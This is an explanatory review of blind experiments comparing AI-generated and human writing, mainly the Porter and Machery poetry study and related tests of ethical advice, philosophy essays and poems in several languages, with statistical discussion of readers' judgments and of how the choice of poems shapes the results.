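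Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran the same kind of comparison with 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 business students and 100 lay readers from Prolific. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They point out that GPT-4o's training period partly overlapped with the columns that Dillion and colleagues used. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the styles more alike.

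Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one:

| Judges | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lay readers | 59.6% |
| Experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the lay readers' preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so they might have favoured either author by a wide margin. Their choices rule out a near-unanimous preference for Appiah but are too few to establish that GPT-4 was as good.

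Some participants also answered too quickly, as Marcus had feared. Meincke and colleagues discarded every response given less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared, which removed 46 responses from the business students and none from the experts. In a larger experiment with the same dilemmas, 212 lay readers who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time, a smaller preference than in the first sample.

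The judges did not have to identify which advice came from a machine, so the study does not measure whether they could. It measures usefulness, which suits an advice column but is only part of what philosophers look for. Advice can help a letter writer without containing an idea or argument that a philosopher would find new. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

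### Ranking ideas from an encyclopedia

Jacob Pfau designed a test of whether an AI can produce new philosophical ideas. He set out the rules in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Each of three judges, all with a philosophy degree or studying for one, would read summaries of four ideas, each under a page. Three ideas would come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reference work written by specialists, and would be new to the judge, and the fourth would come from an AI. The judge would rank the four by how impressed she would be if a peer had thought of them.

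The AI would pass with a judge if its idea came third or better, and it needed to pass with two of the three. Suppose its ideas were exactly as impressive as the encyclopedia's, so that each was equally likely to take any of the four places. It would then pass with each judge with probability 3/4, and with at least two of them with probability

(3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) ≈ 0.84

Even if each judge ranked the AI's idea last half the time, the AI would still have a 50% chance of passing overall. The test therefore requires only that the AI's ideas are not usually the worst of the four. Pfau would also choose ideas that gave the AI the best chance, which would make a human part of the process.

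The AI's idea had to be original, and the prompt could not include ideas from the same subfield. Each summary would describe earlier views so that judges could see what the idea added. Pfau intended to word the summaries so that their source was unclear, although a judge who recognised the AI's idea could still rank it. Such summaries remove many of the signs that a machine wrote the prose, but they also limit the test to measuring the ideas and not the writing.

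Pfau planned to run the test in late 2025. That December, traders on Manifold put the chance of a pass at 19%, in a market due to close on 2 January. If they expected him to follow the rules as written, that probability implies that each judge would put the AI's idea last about 72% of the time. It is unclear whether Pfau ever ran the test, and the market had not been resolved at that point.

### Essays that readers know to be AI-generated

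Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, have organised a contest for whole essays. In *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), they invite each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI must generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants must explain in a separate report how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Cian Dorr. Entries are due by 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January 2027. The three main prizes total $6,000, and another $5,000 will be awarded for creative methods.

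These judges are far better qualified than most in the earlier tests, and they will assess whole essays. But they know that every entry is mainly the work of an AI, and they will have no human essays for comparison. The contest can therefore show what leading philosophers think of the best essays people can get from current models, but not whether they would have preferred those essays to a colleague's if they had not known the source.

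The philosopher Jason Bridges asked GPT-5 for a 1,000-word essay on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Bridges supplied the thesis that Scanlon neglects what we owe to others as particular individuals. Brian Leiter published the essay on his blog, Leiter Reports, in the post *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?*, and called it "alarmingly competent".

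The essay was long enough to include steps that DigiDan's paragraphs lacked, such as a possible reply from Scanlon to an objection and an answer to that reply. But its first and third parts make much the same point about friendship, that Scanlon counts it only as a kind of reason that anyone might have. One commenter wanted an example to illustrate Scanlon's thinking. Another thought that AI-written work was not yet good enough to pass most peer review. All the commenters knew that an AI had written the essay, so their reactions cannot replace a blind test.

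### Why full-length blind tests are hard to run

A limited search found no blind comparison of full-length philosophical essays by people and by models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. None of the tests described so far combines expert judges, long texts and concealed authorship.

| Test | Human texts | Judges | Length | Source hidden? | What readers judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Students' answers | Lay readers | 50–70 words | Yes | Quality, then authorship |
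| Garcia and colleagues | Answers by study participants | Lay readers | Short justifications | Yes | Authorship and agreement |
| Dillion and colleagues | Appiah's column | Lay readers | Newspaper advice | Yes | Quality and authorship |
| Meincke and colleagues | Appiah's column | Experts, students and lay readers | Newspaper advice | Yes | Usefulness |
| Pfau (planned) | Encyclopedia ideas | People trained in philosophy | Under a page | As far as possible | Quality of ideas |
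| AI Philosophy Competition | None | Experts | Essays | No | Quality |

One obstacle is the experts' time. At 200 words a minute, a pair of 8,000-word articles takes 80 minutes to read, not counting the time spent deciding which is better. Ten philosophers who each compared four pairs would spend more than five hours each reading and produce only 40 judgments. Even if they had no preference, they could by chance choose the AI's article in anywhere from about 35% to 65% of the pairs. Distinguishing a real preference of 60% from an even split would require roughly 200 judgments.

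Suitable human essays are also hard to find. Specialists may have read the best published articles, and the models may have trained on them. Meincke and colleagues avoided the training problem by using recent columns, but philosophy articles often circulate as drafts or talks long before publication. Researchers could commission new essays, but they would have to persuade good philosophers to write thousands of words for an experiment, and the results may not be the philosophers' best work.

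The author is harder to conceal in longer texts, and a judge who decides partway through that a machine wrote the essay is no longer rating it blind. A machine's habits of phrasing have more chances to recur in 8,000 words than in 60, and an invented reference can reveal at once that a machine wrote the text. Editors could remove these signs, but the essay would then be partly their work. Aharoni and colleagues kept their readers' first ratings blind by not mentioning AI until later. That is less likely to work with philosophers who, as the comments on Leiter's blog show, already worry a great deal about AI-written student essays.

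Journals offer a partial solution, since philosophers who review submissions often don't know who wrote them. In June 2025, traders in Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* gave a 45% chance that a leading philosophy journal would accept an original article by an AI by the end of 2028. An acceptance would mean experts had found a full-length AI article good enough to publish, but interpreting it would also require knowing how many AI articles the journals had rejected and how often they accept comparable articles by people.

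## The test with poems by ten famous poets and by ChatGPT

A short poem takes about a minute to read, so researchers can collect thousands of judgments of whole works from lay readers, which nobody has done with philosophical essays. Porter and Machery had 1,634 readers for their first experiment, the authorship task, and 696 others for their second, the rating task. The results describe one early chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5, which wrote the poems. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, long before the study appeared in November 2024.

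### The hundred poems

The ten poets were Geoffrey Chaucer, William Shakespeare and the seventeenth-century Samuel Butler; Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman and Lord Byron from the nineteenth century; Sylvia Plath, Allen Ginsberg and T. S. Eliot from the twentieth; and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still alive. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the researchers took five poems by each from an online database, mypoeticside.com, and avoided the poets' most popular works, which readers might have recognised without having to judge who wrote them.

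ChatGPT wrote another fifty poems. The researchers gave it the prompt "Write a short poem in the style of" followed by a poet's name, and kept the first five poems it produced for each poet. Readers therefore saw what the chatbot ordinarily returned to a one-line request. A skilled user might have got better poems with a longer prompt and more attempts.

Keeping the first five also meant including some copied text. Davis found that one imitation of Chaucer is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. One imitation of Byron begins with a famous line of his, and one of Dickinson begins with a whole stanza of hers. Readers therefore had some reason to call these poems human. But the three poems account for only about 490 of the 16,340 judgments in the first experiment. Even if all of those judgments had been "human", leaving them out would raise the readers' accuracy only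 from 46.6% to about 48%.

### Slightly worse than guessing

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each reader one poet, told them the poet's name, and showed them the real poems and the imitations in random order. Readers judged whether the poet or ChatGPT wrote each poem, said how confident they were, and could explain their answers. They were right 46.6% of the time, while random guessing would have given 50%.

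This is only slightly below chance. The average reader got 4.66 poems right out of ten, while guessing would get five right on average, a difference of about one extra mistake for every three readers. On the common scale, d′ is about −0.17, compared with 1.05 for the experts on Dennett.

With 16,340 judgments, however, luck alone would seldom move the overall share by more than 0.8 percentage points, and the shortfall is 3.4 points. Porter and Machery report a chi-squared value of 75.13, so pure guessing would produce a difference this large far less than once in 10,000 tries.

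Half the poems were by people, so an accuracy of 46.6% means that readers called ChatGPT's poems human 6.8 percentage points more often than they did the poets'. If readers called half of all the poems human, for example, they would have said it of about 53% of ChatGPT's and 47% of the poets'. The researchers express the same result as an odds ratio of 0.758, which means that the odds of a reader calling a poet's poem human were about three quarters of the odds for one of ChatGPT's.

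Readers also hardly agreed with each other. Fleiss's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.005. If both answers were equally common, two readers of the same poem gave the same answer 50.25% of the time. Porter and Machery concluded that the readers found the task very difficult and were partly answering at random.

A kappa this low is consistent with a systematic error. The 6.8-point gap would by itself produce a kappa of just under 0.005, because when everyone leans very slightly in the same direction, any two people still disagree almost as often as if they had tossed coins.

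Pure guessing would have brought the readers' accuracy close to 50% over so many judgments, so they must have responded to some real difference between the poems and, on balance, misread it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers in a 2018 test of Deepspeare, an earlier poetry program, were right 53% of the time, about as far above chance as these readers were below it.

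A few odd poems are unlikely to have caused the gap, because there were 50 poems on each side. The chi-squared test doesn't rule this out, since it treats the judgments as independent although about 163 readers judged each poem. But even if the share of readers who call a poem human varied between poems with a standard deviation of ten points, for reasons unrelated to authorship, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a standard error of two points. The observed difference is more than three times that. Also, according to the press release at Nature Asia, the five poems that readers were least likely to call human were all by real poets, which would happen only about once in 36 times if authorship made no difference.

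### "More human than human"

Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) quotes Machery as saying that AI-generated poems, like AI-generated paintings and faces, are now "more human than human". In this literature, the phrase means that people judge AI works to be human-made more often than they judge human works to be. For the poems, the rates were roughly 53% and 47%. Davis calls the phrase misleading, and someone who saw it in a headline might reasonably think it meant that ChatGPT conveys human experience better than Dickinson does.

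The finding depends as much on what readers expect of machines as on the poems. Someone who expects a machine to write nonsense will take a clear, regular poem for a person's, while those same qualities may make it seem machine-written to someone who has read a lot of chatbot verse. Porter and Machery think that their readers underestimated how human generative AI can seem. If so, a repeat of the test with the same hundred poems could show no effect, or the reverse, once people are used to AI verse.

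### Which poems readers preferred

For the second experiment, the researchers drew ten of the hundred poems at random, five by poets and five by ChatGPT, and all 696 readers read the same ten. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the AI poems imitated the other five poets. Readers scored each poem from 1 to 7 on the 14 qualities, including imagery, wit and how well the poem conveyed a theme.

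ChatGPT's poems scored 1.045 points higher than the poets' on overall quality in the researchers' statistical model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a similar gap in *Beauty Is Human* when they reanalysed the public data for the 230 readers who had no information about the authors. These readers rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 on average and the poets' 4.18, which is close to the middle of the scale.

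The same 230 readers also guessed who had written each poem, and they did about as badly as the readers in the first experiment:

| | First experiment | Second experiment, readers without information |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,634 | 230 |
| Poems | 100 | 10 |
| Judgments of authorship | 16,340 | 2,300 |
| Share correct | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| How much more often readers called AI poems human | 6.8 points | 5.4 points |
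| Did readers rate each poem before guessing? | No | Yes |

These readers rated the two groups of poems more than a point apart out of seven, but failed when they had to say which group was which. The word "indistinguishable" in the study's title therefore fits their guesses about authorship but not their experience of the poems.

Originality was the only quality on which the two groups of poems did not reliably differ. Readers who like a poem tend to score it highly on everything, and Chen and colleagues treat the 14 ratings as strongly related measures of a single evaluation. The higher scores for beauty and rhythm are therefore largely one finding, and the different result for originality is more informative. These readers enjoyed ChatGPT's poems more but did not find them more original. However, they were poorly placed to judge originality, since recognising a new way of writing requires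 some familiarity with earlier poetry.

The meaning of a high rating is also open to argument. Andrew Dean, a literary scholar at Deakin University, suggests in remarks quoted by Smithsonian magazine that readers who prefer AI poetry are expressing their frustration with writing "that does not yield to their attention". On that view, the human poems' rating of 4.18 partly reflects how much effort online survey participants will spend on Eliot. The ratings are still honest reports of preference, but they record a first encounter with each poem. Participants were not asked to reread the poems, and some poems are more rewarding on a third or fourth reading.

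### What a label did to the ratings

The researchers randomly assigned the 696 readers to three groups. The first group was told that each poem was by a named poet, and the second was told that each poem was "written by an AI program". The third group, the 230 readers in the table, saw the poems with no author given. All three groups read the same ten poems, so half of the labels in each of the first two groups were false.

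Readers who saw the AI label scored the poems 0.814 points lower for overall quality than readers who saw a poet's name. Their scores were lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written the poem. The label affected overall quality scores somewhat less than whether a person or AI had written the poem. If the two effects add together, a correctly labeled AI poem would still score about 0.2 points above a correctly labeled human poem.

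Chen and colleagues note that the human label, unlike the AI label, also names a known poet. The 0.814-point difference may therefore reflect prejudice against machines, respect for a famous name, or both. The researchers could have separated these effects by telling a fourth group that an unknown poet had written the poems.

Readers may also have lowered their scores for different reasons. Porter and Machery see a mismatch between expectations and reality, since readers expected AI poems to be worse but preferred them when they had no label. Jen Benka, a former president of the Academy of American Poets, suggests in Lit Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* that readers want a human guide and take comfort in imagining another person behind the words. If Benka is right, a reader who lowers her score on learning that a program wrote the poem has lost something she valued, rather than misjudged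 the poem's quality. A seven-point scale for overall quality cannot show whether that loss or a low expectation of machines lowered the score.

The readers without a label were told on the consent page that the study was about perceptions of authorship in poetry, and after rating each poem they had to say whether a person or an AI had written it. They therefore knew from the second poem onwards that AI was a possibility, unlike the readers in Aharoni and colleagues' study of moral judgments, so suspicion may have affected even their ratings somewhat.

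### From an easy poem to the wrong author

Porter and Machery use the ratings to explain the wrong guesses. In their account, readers find ChatGPT's poems easier to understand than the famous poets' poems, and so like them more. Readers also expect to like poems by people more than poems by machines, so they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote the poem. By the same reasoning, they attribute a difficult poem by Eliot to a machine because they enjoy it less.

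The evidence for the first step comes mostly from readers' written explanations in the first experiment. They used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. The poem they most often mistook for a machine's was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire about a newspaper's readers. According to Smithsonian magazine, one reader objected in capital letters that it made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings.

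ChatGPT's poems rarely raise such doubts. Its imitation of Plath has the phrase "My mind a tangled mess" in the second line and describes the speaker as "alone and lost" in the last stanza, so the poem is clearly about sadness. The rhymes are equally plain. Porter told New Scientist that Dickinson sometimes breaks the expected rhyme scheme on purpose, but the imitations of her never do.

The five-to-one ratio comes from a small part of the evidence. Chen and colleagues count 5,238 explanations, written by 950 of the 1,634 readers, and 173 of these explanations, about 3%, used the phrase. The texts make it plausible that most readers found the AI poems easier, but the researchers never asked how easy each poem was, and clarity was not among the 14 qualities.

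There is less evidence that readers like a poem more when it is easier to understand. They may have preferred ChatGPT's poems for that reason, but they may also have enjoyed the steady rhymes or disliked Middle English spelling. An experiment could test this by giving some readers a short note on what Eliot's poem is about. If the explanation is right, those readers should like the poem more and be more likely to call it human.

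The researchers rely on the framing conditions to show that readers expect human poems to be better. Readers who believed that a machine had written a poem gave it lower scores, as one would expect if they thought machines wrote worse poems. This evidence is indirect, because a reader might mark down an AI poem on principle, or for the reason Benka gives, without having expected to enjoy it less.

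The last step, from liking a poem to naming a human author, is supported by the most data. Readers who saw no label rated each poem and then immediately guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. Once Porter and Machery accounted for the ratings, a poem's real author no longer helped to predict what readers would guess.

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly readers' ratings of a poem's overall quality were linked to their judging it human. They compared different readers' ratings of the same poem, and allowed for some readers' general tendency to answer "human". Each additional point for quality went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the probability that the reader would call the poem human. The rise was nearly the same for ChatGPT's poems (11.7) and the poets' (11.4), so readers applied much the same rule to both.

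This connection is more than strong enough to account for the errors. These readers rated ChatGPT's poems 1.12 points higher than the poets' poems. At 11.5 percentage points per rating point, they should have called ChatGPT's poems human about 13 percentage points more often. The actual difference was 5.4, so other clues may have moved readers seven or eight percentage points towards the right answer. Perhaps they noticed something mechanical in ChatGPT's verse but gave more weight to their enjoyment. The calculation is rough because it applies a pattern found among readers of the same poem to differences between poems.

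The analysis that removed the effect of authorship was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned it before seeing the data. People who search a finished dataset for an explanation can usually find one that fits, but it may not hold for another group of readers. The reanalysis cannot rule this out, because it uses the same readers and the same ten poems, and its analyses were not planned in advance either.

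Liking a poem and believing that a person wrote it can also influence each other. A reader may suspect from the opening lines that a person wrote the poem and enjoy it more for that reason. The framing conditions show that beliefs about the author can change ratings, and by a similar amount. Readers who saw no label rated poems they judged human 0.89 points higher than poems they judged to be AI, while ratings differed by 0.81 points between the two labels. Readers rated each poem before recording their judgment of its author, but they may already have suspected who wrote it. Chen and colleagues do not settle which influenced the other.

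However, belief in a human author can explain little of the readers' preference for ChatGPT's poems. Readers took these poems for human only 5.4 percentage points more often than the poets' poems. If this belief adds 0.89 points to a rating, the difference would raise the average rating of the AI poems by about 0.05 points, but the actual gap is 1.12 points. Nearly all of the preference must come from something in the texts. Belief could still have strengthened the connection between ratings and guesses, in which case enjoyment caused fewer of the wrong guesses than the figure of 11.5 suggests.

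Readers may also have taken a poem's difficulty as a sign of a machine author, regardless of whether they enjoyed the poem. Someone who thinks that programs produce nonsense, and to whom Eliot's poem looks like nonsense, will conclude that a program wrote it. She will probably dislike the poem too, but her conclusion doesn't depend on that. The capital-letter complaint about Eliot fits this account at least as well as the one that involves enjoyment. Porter and Machery mention both possibilities, since they also say that readers mistook the complexity of human poems for incoherence. A perfectly clear but dull poem could help distinguish the two accounts, because readers who look for nonsense should call it human, while readers who go by their enjoyment should call it a machine's.

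The readers' own explanations give partial support to an inference from quality. Chen and colleagues sorted them by keyword:

| What the explanation mentions | Share of explanations | How often the reader judged the poem human |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, emotion, meaning or creativity | 8.5% | 90% |
| Liking or loving the poem | 4.2% | 60% |
| Lack of merit ("generic", "lifeless") | 4.4% | 7% |
| All explanations | 100% | 53% |

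Readers who mentioned beauty or emotion nearly always thought that a person had written the poem. But readers who simply said they liked it were only slightly more likely than everyone else to think so. This suggests that expressiveness, more than enjoyment, persuaded people that the author was human. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated, because the list of keywords includes phrases such as "human touch", which more or less repeat the reader's answer. The great majority of explanations mention none of these things.

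The connection between liking a work and thinking a person made it also appears with pictures. In their main study, Chen and colleagues used an online test in which 9,152 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or an AI and then named their favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". The figure was about the same for AI pictures and human ones. Since people chose a favourite after judging all the pictures, they may have chosen from those they already believed to be human. It is therefore also unclear here whether liking a work leads people to think a person made it, or the reverse.

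### Ten poems as a sample

With 696 readers in the second experiment, the gap of 1.12 points between the average ratings has a standard error of only 0.09 in the reanalysis. This standard error describes how much the gap would vary with other readers of the same ten poems. To draw conclusions about poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets in general, one has to treat the poem as the unit of analysis, and there were only five on each side.

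A simple test uses nothing but their order. All five AI poems ranked above all five human ones. There are

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

ways to divide ten places in a ranking between two groups of five. If authorship made no difference, each would be equally likely, so chance would put all the AI poems on top once in 252 times. A clean sweep by the poets would have been just as remarkable, and the chance of one or the other is 1 in 126. No other result from ten poems could have been stronger evidence of a difference, and leaving out any one poem would not disturb the pattern.

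The test rules out chance fairly well. It cannot correct for the makeup of the sample, which was a hundred poems by ten poets and ChatGPT, whose imitations were all written from a single prompt.

The ten poems also make it impossible to separate the effect of AI authorship from differences between the poets. No poet appears on both sides, so readers compared Eliot and Chaucer with imitations of Whitman and Plath, but never Whitman with an imitation of Whitman. Some of these poets are much harder to read than others. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection are in Middle English, as Davis notes, and most survey participants would struggle with that whatever they thought of AI. If the draw had put Byron and Whitman on the human side and imitations of Chaucer and Eliot on the other, the gap might have been smaller, or possibly larger, but there is no way to tell from a single draw.

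The first experiment is much stronger in this respect. It used all hundred poems, and every reader compared a poet's work with imitations of that poet. But its readers did not rate the poems. So the evidence that people call ChatGPT's poems human more often than real ones comes from fifty poems of each kind, but the evidence that people prefer ChatGPT's poems, and that this preference misleads them about the author, comes from only five of each kind.

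### Readers who seldom read poetry

The researchers recruited both groups through Prolific from people living in the United States, and included no experts. In the first experiment, 90.4% said they read poetry a few times a year or less, and 55.8% said they were not very familiar with it. Two thirds (66.8%) were not at all familiar with the poet assigned to them, so the poet's name can't have helped them much. In effect, they had to decide whether a text sounded like a person or a program, as the lay readers in the Dennett test did.

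Porter and Machery found that readers who reported more experience of poetry did no better. The sample can't show whether expertise helps in this task, because only about 157 of the 1,634 readers read poetry more than a few times a year, and even someone who reads a poem every month has much less expertise than a scholar of Dickinson.

If ten of those 157 were real experts, as sensitive to the difference as the Dennett experts were (a d′ of 1.05) and with no leaning towards either answer, they would be right about 70% of the time on single poems. They would raise the group's average by about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of that average is about 1.3 points, so the researchers would probably not have noticed them.

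The comparison does show that, among people who read little poetry, reading slightly more makes no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues found a similar result for writing poetry in the second experiment. Readers who wrote poetry themselves tied their guesses to their ratings at least as closely as the others did, with a rise of 13.2 percentage points for each point of quality. However, most people who write poems have had no long training in poetry.

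A later study, *Creating a digital poet* (2026), used better-prepared readers. In it, 32 humanities students and 18 graduates judged poems by established poets and by a language model, and the study again describes the two kinds of poem as indistinguishable. But each participant judged only six poems, and the resulting 300 judgments are too few to detect an error of the size that Porter and Machery found, 3.4 points below chance.

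## How the choice of poems changes the result

A blind comparison can include only a few of the poems a poet has written or a language model could produce. The people who run the test choose which ones readers see, and a different choice can produce a different winner. Researchers measured this effect for AI-generated poems before ChatGPT existed.

### Hand-picked and random poems

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. The two researchers jointly chose the best continuation for one group of readers and drew one at random from the same outputs for another group. Each of the 185 readers saw ten pairs of poems, one by a poet and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for identifying the author correctly.

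Readers who saw the hand-picked poems got an average of 5.37 pairs out of ten right (d′ = 0.13), and those who saw the random ones got 6.55 (d′ = 0.56). Only the higher score differed significantly from guessing, but the lower score has a confidence interval of about 50% to 58%, so those readers may have had some slight ability. The difference of 12 percentage points between the groups is therefore more secure than the result the study is often cited for, that readers fail when a person picks the poems and succeed when nobody does. The payment makes it less likely that readers failed for lack of effort, though €0.50 is a small incentive.

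Another 384 readers chose the poem they preferred in each pair. They chose the poet's 62% of the time against hand-picked GPT-2 poems and 67% of the time against random ones. Knowing which poem was which made no significant difference to their choices. Hand-picking therefore did much more to help GPT-2's poems pass as human than to make readers prefer them. Against the hand-picked poems, readers preferred the poet's work more often (62%) than other readers correctly identified it (54%).

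In an earlier experiment, Köbis and Mossink used poems by amateurs. Thirty people recruited online each wrote a poem from two given opening lines. The task took about 11 minutes and offered a chance to win €2. The researchers drew 20 of the acceptable poems at random, but chose GPT-2's entries from outputs that had some recognisable feature of poetry, such as rhyme or rhythm. Readers could not tell the human and machine poems apart (50.2% correct), but they preferred the amateurs' poems in 57% of pairs.

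Selection played a larger role in a Japanese study, *Does human–AI collaboration* (Hitsuwari, Ueda and colleagues, 2023), in which 385 people rated haiku. According to Analytics Drift, 40 of the haiku were by professional poets and 40 were by AI, of which people had selected 20 and left the other 20 unselected. Jiji Press reported average scores of 4.56 for the selected AI haiku, 4.15 for the poets' and 4.14 for the unselected AI haiku. ForkLog describes the scale as seven-point in *Study finds people cannot distinguish AI-generated haiku from human-written haiku*. Readers also could not tell which haiku were by poets.

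The same program wrote both sets of AI haiku, so its 0.42-point gain came from the people who selected the poems. Kyoto University (2022) noted in its Japanese press release that the people who picked the haiku and many of the raters were amateurs, and that experts might judge the poems quite differently. The gain may partly reflect shared taste, since amateurs are well placed to guess what other amateurs will enjoy. If haiku masters had picked the AI poems, the same raters might have liked them less.

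Human involvement does not always give AI writing the advantage. In *The Pure Poet*, Gunser, Gottschling and colleagues (2022) took the openings of 18 German texts by Kafka, Hölderlin, Celan and the comic poet Robert Gernhardt. People with a professional background in literature continued each text twice, once on their own and once with a writing tool built on GPT-2, whose output they could edit only to a limited extent. In one study, 120 readers compared the two kinds of continuation. In another, 302 readers compared the AI-assisted continuations with the original ones.

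Readers in both studies rated the purely human texts as better written and more inspiring, fascinating, interesting and aesthetic. One possible reason is that every AI-assisted continuation went into the test, including the weak ones, whereas the people who selected haiku could leave out the failures.

These studies are now out of date as measures of what machines can write. Readers took GPT-2's poems for human work only when a person had picked the best ones, and they still preferred the poets' poems. Porter and Machery later used the first five poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style, and readers took these for human work and rated them higher than the poets' own.

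### Typical poems and best poems

Selection can reverse the order of two authors even when readers judge every poem perfectly. Suppose an ideal critic scores ten poems by a poet and ten by a machine on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are invented:

| | Scores | Typical poem (median) | Best poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Machine | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6 | 7 |

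If researchers pair the poems at random, the machine's poem is better in 69 of the 100 possible pairs, the poet's is better in 22, and nine are ties. If they compare each author's best poem, the poet wins easily. Both results are correct. Researchers should compare typical poems to learn what readers will come across online, and the best poems to learn whether a machine can write one worth remembering, since a poet's reputation may rest on a dozen poems out of hundreds.

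Generating more poems would not necessarily help this machine catch up with the poet. If its scores follow a bell curve with the same average (6.1) and standard deviation (0.7) as in the table, the best of a thousand poems would score about 8.4, well below the poet's 10. Selection can only find poems that the machine sometimes writes, so it helps most when the machine's work varies a lot. That may be one reason it made such a difference for GPT-2.

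It is harder to establish whether real poets vary more in quality than models do. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, collected 1,513 English poems by 11 authors and had three models each write 1,513 imitations. After they removed common words such as "the", the human poems contained 13,574 different words. The models' poems were longer in total but contained only 5,868 to 8,480 different words per model. This suggests that the human poems were more varied, but some of that variety comes from having 11 authors, and a wide vocabulary doesn't establish a wide range of quality.

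Published poems have also been selected. A poet discards drafts, an editor rejects some of what remains, and an anthologist may choose again. When researchers compare a published poem with a model's first output, only the model's poem is unselected, though they describe the whole test that way. The hand-picked condition in Köbis and Mossink's study is closer to a comparison of best with best, and the poets won it. Porter and Machery, by contrast, avoided each poet's most popular works, which may have excluded some of the best.

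### Tests with newer models

For the Czech study *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová and her colleagues cut published poems at a natural break, such as the end of a stanza, and asked GPT-4.5 in March 2025 for one more stanza. They used whatever it returned, without choosing or editing, because they wanted to test the sort of text that people will post online with minimal effort. They compared these stanzas with the ones the poets had written next. Each of 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, judged 16 stanzas and never saw both versions of the same one.

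Readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, close to the 46.6% in Porter and Machery's test. The confidence interval runs from 43.3% to 48.3%, so these readers also did slightly worse than guessing, although the study's abstract describes the result as chance level. They liked the AI stanzas more, giving them an average of 2.0 on a five-step scale, compared with 1.4 for the poets' stanzas. A newer model, writing in a language with far less training text than English, therefore produced much the same result as GPT-3.5 without favorable selection of stanzas.

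*Creating a digital poet* obtained its poems very differently. In 14 sessions over seven months, its authors taught GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry much as they would teach a workshop, introducing principles, criticising drafts and asking for revisions. They then had it write 30 poems from a plain prompt. They kept 20, avoiding near-duplicates and looking for a range of topics, and lost two to recording problems. Readers judged these poems to be human 52% of the time, and poems by leading Israeli poets 54% of the time. The result reflects months of expert teaching as well as GPT-4's own ability.

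Instructions can make a large difference even with a recent model. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had a human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from a basic prompt, and one that it wrote with guidance on poetic form. First place earned two points and second place one, so random ranking would give each kind of poem about 40 points per judge. The human poems averaged 48.8, the guided ones 45.0 and the basic ones 26.2.

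The basic poems did significantly worse than both the guided and the human poems. The study did not detect a difference between the latter two, but as the paper notes, this does not establish that they are equally good. A test of only the basic poems would have suggested that GPT-5.2 still writes noticeably unnatural Korean verse, while one of only the guided poems would have suggested that it writes almost as well as people do. These judges had more training than the lay readers in most such tests, which may be why the basic poems did not fool them.

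| Test | Model | How the researchers obtained the AI poems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | GPT-3.5 | First five for each poet | 46.6% correct |
| *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* | GPT-4.5 | No selection or editing | 45.8% correct |
| *Creating a digital poet* | GPT-4 | Seven months of teaching, then 18 of 30 poems | 51% correct |
| *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* | GPT-5.2 | Basic prompt, or guidance on form | Only the basic poems ranked clearly below human ones |

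Readers can score low without guessing. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems by people and by AI. Their average macro-F1 was 39.28%. This score is high when a judge finds most poems of both kinds with few false alarms. On a set split evenly between the two kinds, someone guessing at random would score about 50%, and someone who called every poem human would score 33%. A score of 39% could therefore mean that the readers leaned heavily towards one answer, even if they had some sense of the difference. Macro-F1 scores can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table.

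Programs can now select the poems too. In *Shaer* (2026), which compares systems for writing Arabic poetry, three language models scored the candidate poems, and human readers rated only the selected ones. Those poems were not typical of the systems' output, even though no person had picked them. A study therefore has to report how many poems the system wrote for each one that readers saw, as well as whether people did the selecting.

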